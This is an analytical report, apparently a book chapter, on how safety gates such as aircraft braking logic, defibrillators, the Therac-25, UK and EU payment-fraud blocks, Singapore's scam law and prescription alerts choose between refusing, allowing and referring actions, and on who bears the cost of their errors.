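The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident. The crew had continued despite an excessive tailwind, and they could still have abandoned the landing. But the commission found that the aircraft's design had limited the braking available and that the crew could not override the lock, even in an emergency. It recommended that Airbus study letting crews use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the logic blocks them. The switches at Warsaw worked, but the rule for combining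 their signals did not suit a landing on one wheel. A third sensor and a majority vote would address a different problem, a faulty switch.

### When the machine should have the last word

The pilots at Warsaw were right that they needed to brake, even though they wrongly believed that both main gears were on the ground. Whether an override would improve safety in general depends on how often people would use it correctly.

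Inagaki and Sheridan examine this with probabilities. Besides the lane-change case, they consider a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows suddenly. A warning prevents the crash only if the computer recognises the danger, recognises that the driver is not braking, and the driver then responds:

$$P(\text{prevented}) = P(\text{danger recognised}) \times P(\text{inaction recognised}) \times P(\text{driver responds})$$

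Automatic braking removes the last factor. With illustrative values of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.70, a warning prevents 62 per cent of these crashes and automatic braking prevents 89 per cent. The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but this makes a warning even less effective because the driver has less time to react. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machines sometimes need the authority to act without being asked. False alarms are equally frequent under both designs but do more damage when the car brakes, because another vehicle may hit it from behind, so their equations alone are not enough to choose between the designs.

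Flight-envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft's speed, angle of bank and so on within limits, comes in the same hard and soft forms as the lane-change system. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners normally enforce certain limits however hard the pilot pulls, while the controls on Boeing's 777 only become harder to move near the limit.

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 lane changes are unsafe. Based on the figures in the first section, the system intervenes in about 86 of those and wrongly in about 470 safe ones. If drivers override 30 per cent of the correct interventions and 90 per cent of the wrong ones, soft protection permits about 26 unsafe lane changes and 423 safe ones that hard protection would have blocked. Soft protection is then better if an unsafe lane change does less than about 16 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one.

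An override is valuable only to the extent that people can tell when the gate is mistaken. If drivers pushed through equally often whether the system was right or wrong, soft protection would work like hard protection that switched off at random. It would never be the best choice, so the owner should either make the protection hard or remove it.

People may resist even a gate that never errs. Inagaki and Sheridan report driving-simulator experiments in which the computer made no mistakes. Drivers accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a hard block on lane changes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they failed to do, but dislike being stopped from doing what they want.

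Flight-envelope protection also needs a default for bad data. Airbus's computers fail open by dropping some protections when they lose reliable airspeed readings. This prevents false data from blocking the pilots' inputs, but it relies on the crew to fly safely without those protections. In 2009, ice disabled the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447, and the aircraft lost its stall protection. The pilots then stalled the aircraft and did not recover.

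### The automated defibrillator

An automated external defibrillator (AED) delivers an electric shock to restart an effective heartbeat. Its users are usually much less able than pilots to judge whether the machine is right. According to *Evaluation Background* from ECRI, a US organisation that evaluates medical devices, they are typically trained in basic resuscitation but not qualified to interpret heart rhythms. The device analyses the rhythm and enables the shock button only if a shock could help, mainly in ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping.

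A wrong shock can cause pain or set off a lethal rhythm, according to TechNation, a trade magazine for medical equipment staff. Withholding a needed shock can also be fatal. The American Heart Association (AHA) therefore sets goals for both kinds of error. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) compared these goals with results from 285 patients treated by the Paris Fire Brigade.

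| Rhythm | Correct verdict | AHA goal | Correct in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% | 94.9% (657 of 692) |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 100% (16 of 16) |
| No electrical activity | No shock | Over 95% | 99.7% (617 of 619) |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | No shock | Over 95% | 99.3% (1,077 of 1,085) |

A manufacturer's manual on ManualsOnline gives a lower goal, over 75 per cent, for detecting ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. The goals are stricter about wrongly shocking a normal rhythm than about missing fibrillation. One justification is that the device can correct a missed shock at its next analysis, usually within two minutes, but nobody can undo a shock.

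The field results are encouraging but somewhat overstate how well the device works. The study included only patients for whom the AED advised a shock at its first analysis, so it left out anyone whose fibrillation the device missed then. In the later analyses that began during chest compressions, sensitivity was 91.4 per cent. The device judged all 16 normal rhythms correctly, but that is too few to show that it meets a 99 per cent goal, since a device with a true rate of 83 per cent would do the same about one time in 20. Some of the researchers work for Schiller Médical, which makes the device.

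Chest compressions disturb the signal, so they are a good test of how a gate handles bad input. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* found that one AED algorithm detected all fibrillation in clean recordings but only about 72 per cent in those with compression noise. The device in the manual delays its analysis until the signal is clean, so rescuers have to stop compressions.

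The Paris device uses a form of referral instead. It analyses the rhythm for 16 seconds during compressions, and if it detects a shockable rhythm, it prompts a pause and checks again for five seconds on a clean signal. The first analysis wrongly indicated a shock in 8 per cent of non-shockable cases. The second check corrected nearly all of these errors, leaving 3 wrong shock recommendations in 1,465 analyses. However, 76 patients had an unnecessary pause in compressions, with a median length of 10 seconds. This referral works because the second check is fast and uses better evidence than the first.

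### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had replaced many physical interlocks with software checks (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993).

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, and a turntable had to place a metal target and a filter in the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the beam could reach the patient at a dangerous strength. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but the Therac-25 used the same computer to position the turntable and to check its position.

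AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. Leveson and Turner link two Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas, to a software error that the earlier Therac-20 also contained. On the Therac-20, hardware interlocks limited the consequences of the error, and nobody was hurt.

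The software also had a poor default for unexplained faults. It suspended treatment for serious faults and required a full machine reset, but for others it paused and let the operator resume by pressing the P key, up to five times. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator tried four more times, with the same result. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

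The machine should have had a hard stop here instead of a soft one. The operator could not see the beam and had only the faulty display to go on, so the override added no information. Overriding had also become routine. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days, and an operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to them. Canadian regulators asked AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend treatment, but AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three.

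The eventual repairs to the Therac-25 included a separate hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single unsafe pulse. The circuit did not need to detect which part of the software had gone wrong. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use. Such a backup may fail at the same time as the system it is meant to check.

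### Standards for learned safety components

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the engineering of protective systems that have to work when needed. It sets four levels of reliability. For equipment that has to act only occasionally, the rate of dangerous failures must be below 1 in 10 demands at the lowest level and below 1 in 10,000 at the highest. The lane-change system that misses 14 or 15 of every 100 unsafe manoeuvres would not reach the lowest level.

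The comparison is loose because those figures apply to random hardware failures. For software, the standard prescribes development methods, such as testing against a written specification. Those methods suit a learned model poorly because there is no written rule to test it against. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives guidance on using AI in safety functions but sets no requirements. One approach it covers is to put a conventional protective function around the learned component, similar to the Therac-25's single-pulse circuit.

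Under the European Union's machinery regulation, which is binding, a fault in a control system must not create a hazard, and protective devices must stay effective or stop the machine if the power fails. In effect, guards on machinery must fail closed. Machines whose control systems have "self-evolving" behaviour must also stay within their defined task and space, let people correct them at all times, and allow data on safety decisions to be recorded and kept for a year.

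It is unclear which models these extra rules cover. Most learned safety components stop learning before they go on sale, and one could argue that a frozen model no longer evolves. Intertek (2025), which sells testing and certification, argues that frozen models still count as evolving because training has already made their behaviour hard to predict. Intertek would gain business from this reading, but the reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since freezing a model does not make its errors easier to foresee.

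A 2026 change to the EU's AI Act makes the question more important. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the package as simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. The European Commission has until August 2028 to move the safeguards into the machinery regulation, and Ståhl and Romani worry about the gap before then. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake, leaving no record of why. The machinery regulation's rule on recording would help the driver from January 2027, but only if the forklift's model counts as self-evolving.

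### Choosing a default

An owner can work through the following steps separately for close calls, bad inputs and outages.

1. Check whether a refusal leaves everyone in a safe state. If it does, as with a saw, start from refusal. If it does not, as on the runway at Warsaw, the gate needs an emergency override that people can use in the seconds available, or it should fail open.

2. Ask which error people could still put right afterwards. A defibrillator can advise a shock at its next analysis, but nobody can withdraw a dose of radiation. A delay counts as reversible only until the delay itself does harm, as it can when a hard stop holds up a patient's treatment.

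3. Compare the time available with the time a reviewer needs. If the reviewer can answer soon enough and has better evidence than the gate, refer the action. Set a time limit and decide what happens when it expires, because otherwise a long queue turns into a refusal that nobody chose.

4. Estimate how well initiators perform without the gate. If they know it is down and catch a share $a$ of their own harmful actions, failing open costs $r(1-a)L$ per action and failing closed costs $(1-r)B$. Suppose 2 per cent of orders are harmful, with losses of 10 and 1,000 as before. If doctors catch 80 per cent of them, failing open costs 4 and failing closed costs 9.8. If they catch only 30 per cent, failing open costs 14, so the gate should fail closed.

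5. Find out whether an attacker can cause the failure. If so, the ordinary base rate no longer applies, because people who want to do harm will act while the gate is down, and they will not catch their own harmful actions. That favours failing closed, but a gate that fails closed lets the same attacker block everyone else. The owner then needs a fallback that the attacker cannot disable in the same way, such as a separate fixed-rule check or a supervisor with a physical key.

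## Payment blocks and who bears the loss

Banks use permission gates to stop criminals, who adapt to them. Some criminals use a stolen card or password to pose as the customer, while others persuade the real customer to send the money. Banks can use similar software against both kinds of fraud, but the law treats the losses very differently, which affects how cautious a bank makes its gate.

### From instruction to verdict

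Suppose a customer uses a banking app to send £3,000 to a new payee in the UK. The app first authenticates the customer, for example with a fingerprint. The bank's software then scores the payment for fraud risk, usually in well under a second, by comparing the amount, the payee and the device with the customer's past behaviour and known frauds. Nearly all UK banks also run Confirmation of Payee, which checks whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account.

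If the score is low, the bank approves the payment, which usually arrives within seconds over Faster Payments, the main UK system for such transfers. The bank has to decide just as quickly on card payments, because the customer is waiting at the shop's terminal. If the score is somewhat higher, the bank may ask for extra authentication, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, which adds perhaps half a minute. If it is higher still, the bank can refuse the payment or hold it while a fraud team phones the customer.

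Since 30 October 2024, UK firms have had more time for such holds. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out the limits. A bank can hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order arrives if, by the end of the first, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. If the order arrives on a Monday, the bank has to form its suspicion by the end of Tuesday and decide by the end of Friday. It may use the time only to find out from the customer, the police or another relevant party whether it should pay. It must also tell the customer about the delay and the reason, unless that would be unlawful. An unusual payment is not enough on its own to justify a hold, because even people with predictable habits sometimes make one.

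### Stolen cards and persuaded customers

When a thief uses a stolen card, the gate protects the customer from someone else, and extra authentication separates the two people well. Suppose a payment has a 10 per cent chance of being fraudulent and the bank asks for a code that 95 per cent of real cardholders and 5 per cent of thieves can supply. Once the bank receives the right code, the chance of fraud is

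$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 0.6\%$$

In an authorised push payment scam, the criminal deceives the customer into ordering the payment. Authentication does not help, because the real customer is using their own phone and fingerprint and wants to pay. The bank can ask whether the customer is sure, but if 95 per cent of honest payers and 80 per cent of victims say yes, a yes lowers the chance of fraud only from 10 per cent to 8.6 per cent. If the bank releases payments only when the chance of fraud is below 1 per cent, the customer's yes is not enough to release the transfer, although the code is enough to release the card payment.

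Fiona and Robin Philipp, a British couple, lost most of their life savings to a caller posing as a fraud investigator. Lord Leggatt (2023) recounts in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* how the caller convinced them in early 2018 that they had to move their money to "safe accounts". Mrs Philipp went to a Barclays branch twice in March and sent a total of £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each transfer, and both times she confirmed it. A police officer had already visited the couple to warn them, but the caller had persuaded them not to cooperate.

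Barclays froze the account on 16 March, after the police contacted the bank. Three days later Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000, and the couple invented an urgent contract to get the freeze lifted. The bank refused, which saved them the £250,000. The couple did not accept that they had been defrauded until 26 March, after a third police visit.

UK consumers lost £460 million in 2023 to scams in which they authorised the payment, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a study for the Payment Systems Regulator. Total reported fraud losses, which also include payments that customers never authorised, were £1.3 billion in 2025.

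### The duty to pay

UK rules require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after the bank learns of it. When the Philipps lost their money, the rules did not require refunds for payments the customer had authorised. Mrs Philipp therefore sued Barclays, arguing that it should not have followed her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to believe someone was defrauding her.

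The Court of Appeal accepted that a bank could owe its customer such a duty. In July 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, held that a bank has a strict duty to carry out a customer's clear instruction promptly and need not concern itself with "the wisdom or risks of its customer's payment decisions". Earlier cases had required banks to make inquiries if a customer's agent, such as a company director, seemed to be stealing from the customer. In those cases the customer might not have authorised the payment, but Mrs Philipp had plainly authorised hers.

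The ruling still allows a bank to agree in its contract not to pay if it believes that someone has tricked the customer. Without such a term, Barclays had a legal duty to pay and no duty to protect Mrs Philipp from the fraud. She could still pursue a narrower claim over the bank's failure to recover the money, according to Guildhall Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank plc [2023] UKSC 25* (2023). Barclays had first tried to recall the transfers about two months after she reported the fraud. Leggatt left it to regulators and Parliament to decide who should bear such losses, and Parliament had passed a law on this two weeks earlier.

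### Mandatory reimbursement

Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers who lose money to scams over Faster Payments, up to £85,000 per claim. The Bank of England introduced similar rules for CHAPS, a system for large same-day payments. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Charging the receiving firm makes sense because scammers need accounts to collect the money, which the sending firm cannot close.

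The sending firm may deduct up to £100 from a refund. It may also reject a claim if the customer did not take enough care, for example by ignoring a relevant warning. Neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

The scheme leaves out international payments, payments to crypto exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. It would not have covered the Philipps, whose money went abroad. The new power to hold payments would not have covered them either, because it applies only to sterling payments within the UK.

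Some banks were already reimbursing scam victims under a voluntary code introduced in 2019. In 2023, firms that had signed the code reimbursed 68 per cent of the money their customers lost to scams, compared with 17 per cent at other firms, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

### How liability moves the threshold

Let $s$ be the share of a scam loss that the bank bears, and $k$ its share of the cost of a false block. Putting $sL$ and $kB$ into the threshold formula in place of $L$ and $B$ gives the level of risk above which the bank saves money by refusing:

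$$p > \frac{kB}{kB+sL}$$

In this example, a scam causes a loss of £1,000 and a false block causes a loss of £10. The first figure is close to the average loss of about £1,200 per reimbursable claim implied by data from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), while the second is an assumption. When a bank blocks an honest payment, it may lose a fee and some goodwill, but the customer suffers most of the inconvenience, so 0.1 is a plausible value for $k$.

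| Bank's share of a scam loss, $s$ | Bank's share of a false block's cost, $k$ | Bank refuses above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0% |

Society bears the full cost of both scams and refused payments, so the best policy for society is to refuse any payment with a scam risk above 1 per cent. A bank that pays only 1 per cent of scam losses will allow a payment with a 5 per cent risk, because allowing it costs the bank 0.5 on average and refusing it costs 0.95. For society, allowing the same payment costs 50 on average and refusing it costs 9.5.

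When the bank bears half of the loss, it makes the opposite mistake and refuses payments that would cost society less if it passed them. A payment with a 0.5 per cent risk costs society 5 if the bank passes it and about 10 if the bank refuses it. The bank refuses because passing the payment costs it 2.5 and refusing costs it about 1. This mistake costs much less per payment than the first one, but far more payments have low scores than high ones, so the total could still be large.

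A bank's threshold for blocking payments matches society's when the bank bears the same share of fraud losses ($s$) as of the costs of holding up legitimate payments ($k$). British law raised $s$ sharply for many firms and did little about $k$. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's guidance, a bank that holds a payment owes the customer only the interest and charges that result directly, such as a late-payment fee. It does not have to compensate someone who missed an investment because of the delay. Competition may raise $k$ if customers leave banks that block too much.

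The reform changed incentives much more for some firms than for others. Receiving firms had generally paid nothing, and they now pay half. A sending bank that had been refunding 68 per cent of losses by itself may now bear a smaller share, which on this formula would make it slightly less cautious. Frontier Economics found broadly this pattern. Firms outside the voluntary code were more likely to report major new controls, while the code's members said liability had mainly strengthened the case for checking incoming payments. One firm outside the code called liability "the main driver behind the investment". It added machine-learning models and a system to hold and release risky payments, and its losses were about half of what it had forecast.

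The cap weakens banks' incentive to stop very large scam payments. If the Philipps had sent their £700,000 within the UK and made a single claim, the sending bank's compulsory share would have been at most £42,500, or 6 per cent. Such cases are rare, and more than 95 per cent of the value of reimbursable scams is still covered under the cap.

### What the data show since October 2024

By the end of March 2026, firms had repaid £316 million, or 88 per cent of the money lost in reimbursable claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. Consumers had made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were reimbursable. Frontier Economics compares refunds with all confirmed scam losses in its data, including many that the scheme does not cover. On that measure, the share repaid rose from 54 to 65 per cent. The share varied between firms from 21 to 94 per cent, partly because they record claims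 differently.

Losses also fell in the first year of the scheme. The monthly value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21 per cent lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year, and the number of scam payments fell from around 40,000 to 35,000 a month. UK Finance, the banking trade body, reported a rise in claims in 2025, but it counts claims when firms close them, while Frontier counts scams by the date of the payment, as the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* explains. Investment scams can take victims more than a year to notice, so many claims closed in 2025 were for older scams.

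It is harder to show that reimbursement caused the fall, because the rule applied to all firms at the same time and left no comparison group. Frontier Economics points out that scams fell most at the firms that had the highest rates beforehand, where there was most room to improve. That is consistent with reimbursement causing the fall, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back without any change in policy. The interviews with firms are better evidence, because they connect particular investments to the new liability.

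Some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere. Losses to international scams from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the scheme began.

Frontier estimates firms' extra running costs at £44 million to £56 million a year. Subtracting these from the £73 million fall in scams leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Adding £18 million for scams that victims had yet to report, and assuming the scheme caused the whole £39 million rise in international losses, changes the range to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier thinks the true figure is probably positive because scams would otherwise have grown. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how much they would have grown.

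A common objection to refunds is that they make people careless. Firms rejected only 3 per cent of claims for lack of caution, but this is weak evidence that customers were careful, since firms told Frontier that the exception was hard to use. In January 2025 only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the scheme, so refunds could still make people more careless as awareness spreads.

### The missing count of false blocks

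None of these estimates includes a value for legitimate payments that banks wrongly stopped. Frontier Economics reports in the technical volume of its evaluation that firms had added warnings, questions, delays and freezes. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". But firms supplied no comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were genuine. The Financial Conduct Authority expects them to record the length, value and outcome of each delay, so it should be possible to publish such figures.

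If Faster Payments carries roughly 5 billion payments a year, the 35,000 scams that get through each month make up about one payment in 12,000. If the new controls wrongly held just one extra payment in 1,000, they would cause 5 million false holds a year. At £10 each, those holds would cost about £50 million, more than Frontier's highest estimate of the net benefit. The real rate of extra false holds could be much lower, and one firm said its controls now stop fewer genuine payments than they did at first.

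False holds also affect some customers more than others. One firm told Frontier that it concentrates on customers who are "not very tech savvy, the elderly with a lot of balance". If these customers are more likely to be deceived and have more to lose, extra checks on them are reasonable, but an 80-year-old making a genuine payment will then be delayed more often than a 30-year-old doing the same. A false hold can also do a small business much more than £10 of harm, since the held payment may be its staff's wages.

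Firms also freeze or close accounts that they suspect of receiving stolen money. A consumer organisation described a scam victim with very limited mobility who relied heavily on online banking, and for whom a freeze would cause serious difficulty. Frontier judges that the risk of "debanking", in which legitimate customers lose access to accounts, is limited, partly because several large firms expected no material problem. Those firms may see little of the harm, because a person they have turned away is no longer their customer.

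### The EU's conditional refunds

The European Union plans to make banks liable in a narrower set of cases. Under its new payment rules, a transaction that a fraudster initiates or alters counts as unauthorised and the payment firm is liable, according to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough*. Customers tricked into paying through impersonation fraud have a dedicated right to a refund (PwC Legal, 2026). Firms must monitor transactions on both the paying and receiving sides, and Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* notes that failing to monitor affects who gets a refund.

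Under the EU rules, a bank's $s$ would depend on the type of scam and on whether the bank did its monitoring. A bank with good records might then have less reason than a British bank to stop a scam outside the impersonation rule, and less reason to block honest payments. The EU rules would also move some of the cost from banks to online platforms. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* quotes the lead negotiator, René Repasi, saying that platforms where a fraud started will in certain cases have to reimburse banks. Some firms and other groups in the UK have complained that the UK scheme gives platforms too little incentive to act.

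These rules are not yet law. No member state objected to the compromise text when the Council consulted them in March (Council of the EU, 2026). The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, but as of 2 November Parliament still had to hold its second reading (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so banks will not have to comply before the second half of 2028.

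### Overruling a competent adult

Singapore has gone further than Britain or the EU in letting the authorities overrule the customer. Its Protection from Scams Act took effect on 1 July 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), a police officer may order banks to restrict a person's accounts if the officer reasonably believes that the person will send money to a scammer and that the order is necessary to protect the person. Police are to issue an order only as a last resort, after trying to persuade the person.

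An order stops outgoing transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit. It goes by default to the country's seven major retail banks, so the person cannot avoid it by switching between them. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, to a total of about six months. The person has to apply to the police for money to pay bills and daily expenses. The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

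Dawn's *Singapore anti-scam law allows police to seize bank accounts* (2025) explains that before the Act, police could not stop such transfers even when someone was clearly cheating the sender. SingaporeLegalAdvice describes a woman who lost $130,000 despite at least five calls, each lasting more than half an hour, urging her to cancel. In the first half of 2024, victims transferred the money themselves in 86 per cent of scams in Singapore.

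The longer period could matter a great deal, because the Philipps took 16 days from their first transfer to realise what had happened. A hold of four business days would have expired by then, but a 30-day order would not. However, police do not pay for a scam they fail to stop or for a false restriction, so the formula for a bank's incentive does not apply to them. An officer who fears blame for a pensioner's lost savings may restrict too readily, and review by the head of the same police force is a limited safeguard. The ministry's announcement includes no figures on how often police expect to use the power.

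People have long argued that stopping a deceived person does not violate their freedom. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross a bridge that officials know to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill wrote, they may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. Mrs Philipp likewise did not want to give £700,000 to criminals, and refusing the transfer would have served her aim of protecting her savings.

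Mill added a condition that counts against most payment blocks. When there is a danger but no certainty of harm, he thought officials should warn the person and leave the choice to him. A bank that refuses a payment at a 0.2 per cent risk is far from certain, and most of the people it stops understand what they are doing. Some are taking risks they have a right to take, such as lending money to an unreliable brother.

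Mill's preference for a warning also assumes that people will consider it fairly, and a skilled scammer prevents this by telling the victim in advance to expect the warning and ignore it. In such cases, a temporary hold is easier to defend than a refusal, because someone making a legitimate payment waits a few days at most, while a victim gets time away from the scammer's deadline. Fraud teams call their efforts to get through to the victim "breaking the spell". A hold becomes harder to justify as it grows longer or extends from one suspicious payment to the whole account, because it increasingly harms people whose payments were legitimate.

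Customers could also choose their own gate in advance. A bank might let them set a two-day delay on any large payment to a new payee, or require a relative's approval. Changes to the setting would take effect only after a week. The customer decides before a scammer calls, so a bank that later holds the payment is following the customer's own instruction. Leggatt's judgment allows such agreements, but people who do not expect to be deceived are unlikely to sign up.

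## Prescription checks, hard stops and overrides

A bank usually knows more about fraud than the customer whose payment it stops. In a hospital, the software that checks prescriptions often has less information than the doctor, who may know things about the patient that nobody has entered. Hospitals therefore let prescribers override most of these checks, and prescribers usually override them.

### From the order to the pharmacist

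Suppose a patient taking warfarin, which slows blood clotting, develops an infection, and a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Bactrim). The ordering software compares the antibiotic with the patient's other drugs and finds that taking it with warfarin makes bleeding much more likely. It also checks the patient's recorded allergies and whether the dose is within the usual range, which can depend on weight and kidney function.

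*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes the allergy check at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. The check raises an alert if the prescribed drug is on the patient's allergy list, or if it belongs to the same class or broader allergen group as a drug on the list. A recorded reaction to Bactrim can therefore trigger an alert for furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid.

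The software's response depends on how the hospital has graded the problem. It may apply a soft stop or a hard stop, or show a passive note, which is advice rather than a gate because it needs no response. Interrupting prescribers seems to reduce errors. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which prescribers whose alerts required no action were 3.6 times as likely to make an error as those whose alerts required action.

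If the order goes through, a pharmacist can still question it before the patient receives the drug. Unlike the software, the pharmacist can phone the doctor and ask why the patient needs both drugs.

### The Philadelphia trial

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much firmer gate on this pair of drugs, warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Between August 2006 and February 2007, they randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In the first group, the software blocked an order that would combine the drugs unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop". The second group kept the existing arrangement, which relied on a pharmacist.

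The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one of the two drugs, which set off 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 per cent) in the near-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5 per cent) in the other group.

The university's ethics board ended the trial early because the near-hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None came to harm, but the researchers considered the delays clinically important. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because the stop seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the control group looked unethical.

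If the first group had responded to its 194 alerts as the second group did, it would have given the desired response to about 26 of them. The near-hard stop therefore prevented about 85 more reorders and caused four known delays, or one delay for every 21 reorders prevented. Suppose avoiding the combination spares a patient 10 units of harm on average, because most people who take both drugs do not bleed seriously, and delaying an urgent drug causes 300. The stop would then have prevented 850 units of harm and caused 1,200. If a delay caused 100 units instead, the stop would have caused only 400.

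Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2 per cent, but with so few delays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 5 per cent.

The trial is strong evidence that a near-hard stop changes what clinicians do, but much weaker evidence that it improves their decisions. Under the ten-minute measure, giving up an antibiotic the patient needed counted as the desired response. If a pharmacist had persuaded a doctor in the other group to change the order an hour later, that change would not have counted.

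Ordinary soft stops, which doctors can override, have a smaller effect. *Electronic medication alerts reduce inappropriate prescribing of warfarin with interacting drugs* (2006) summarises Adrienne Feldstein and colleagues' study of such alerts. Orders for interacting drugs fell by 15 per cent, from 3,294 to 2,804 per 10,000 warfarin patients. The study covered many drug pairs and compared periods before and after the alerts began, so the figure is only loosely comparable with Philadelphia's.

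### Alert fatigue

The near-hard stop fired 194 times in six months, about once for every five clinicians in its group. Most hospital software interrupts people far more often. Clinicians who see many irrelevant warnings stop reading them, a problem researchers call alert fatigue.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, which reported average override rates from 46 to 96 per cent. Its introduction gives the figure that writers on the subject often cite, that clinicians override 90 to 95 per cent of alerts. Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched prescribers on three heart wards of a London hospital. Their abstract reports that staff overrode 69 per cent of 199 alerts, but their detailed results list 119 alerts and 77 overrides, or 65 per cent. All of these alerts were reminders to review an antibiotic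 or assess the patient's risk of blood clots, so the London figure is weak evidence of how often prescribers override drug interaction warnings.

In the London study, prescribers overrode 80 per cent of alerts during ward rounds and 51 per cent at other times. The difference was larger for the clot-risk reminder, which they overrode 14 out of 15 times on rounds and 6 out of 19 times otherwise. On a round, senior doctors make the decisions and a junior doctor types them in before the group moves to the next bed. The juniors usually did the clot assessments in the afternoon, so a morning reminder was mostly an obstacle.

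A soft stop prevents harm only if doctors heed it, so alert fatigue changes the best threshold. Suppose a cautious gate detects 95 per cent of harmful orders, but fires so often that doctors heed only 10 per cent of its correct warnings. It prevents 9.5 of every 100 harmful orders. A gate that fires less often might detect only 60 per cent, but if doctors heed 40 per cent of its correct warnings, it prevents 24. In this example, the less sensitive gate is safer and interrupts doctors less often. This doesn't apply to a hard stop, which blocks the order whether or not anyone reads the message.

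Hospitals have reasons to keep the extra alerts anyway. The software's owner may be blamed for a warning that never appeared, while the doctor loses the seconds spent on a useless one. A bank is in the same position when it bears half of each scam loss but little of the harm from a false block. Two of the staff interviewed in London also pointed out that the hospital received payments for completed clot assessments.

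Owners and prescribers can also want different things from the same rule. In 2017 North Carolina limited first opioid prescriptions to five days' supply for acute pain and seven after surgery. Blackburn, Joniak-Grant and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, interviewed 14 hospital administrators and 38 prescribers about how hospitals applied the law, including by changing their record systems. The administrators were mainly concerned with compliance, and the prescribers with controlling their patients' pain.

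### Why an override can be right

If most of a gate's warnings are wrong, a doctor who overrides most of them may be acting as the hospital should want. The override rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were appropriate, so many researchers have had pharmacists or doctors review the records and judge each one. The table uses results from four of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers did not consider appropriate.

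| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, intensive care | 93% | 89% | 10 |
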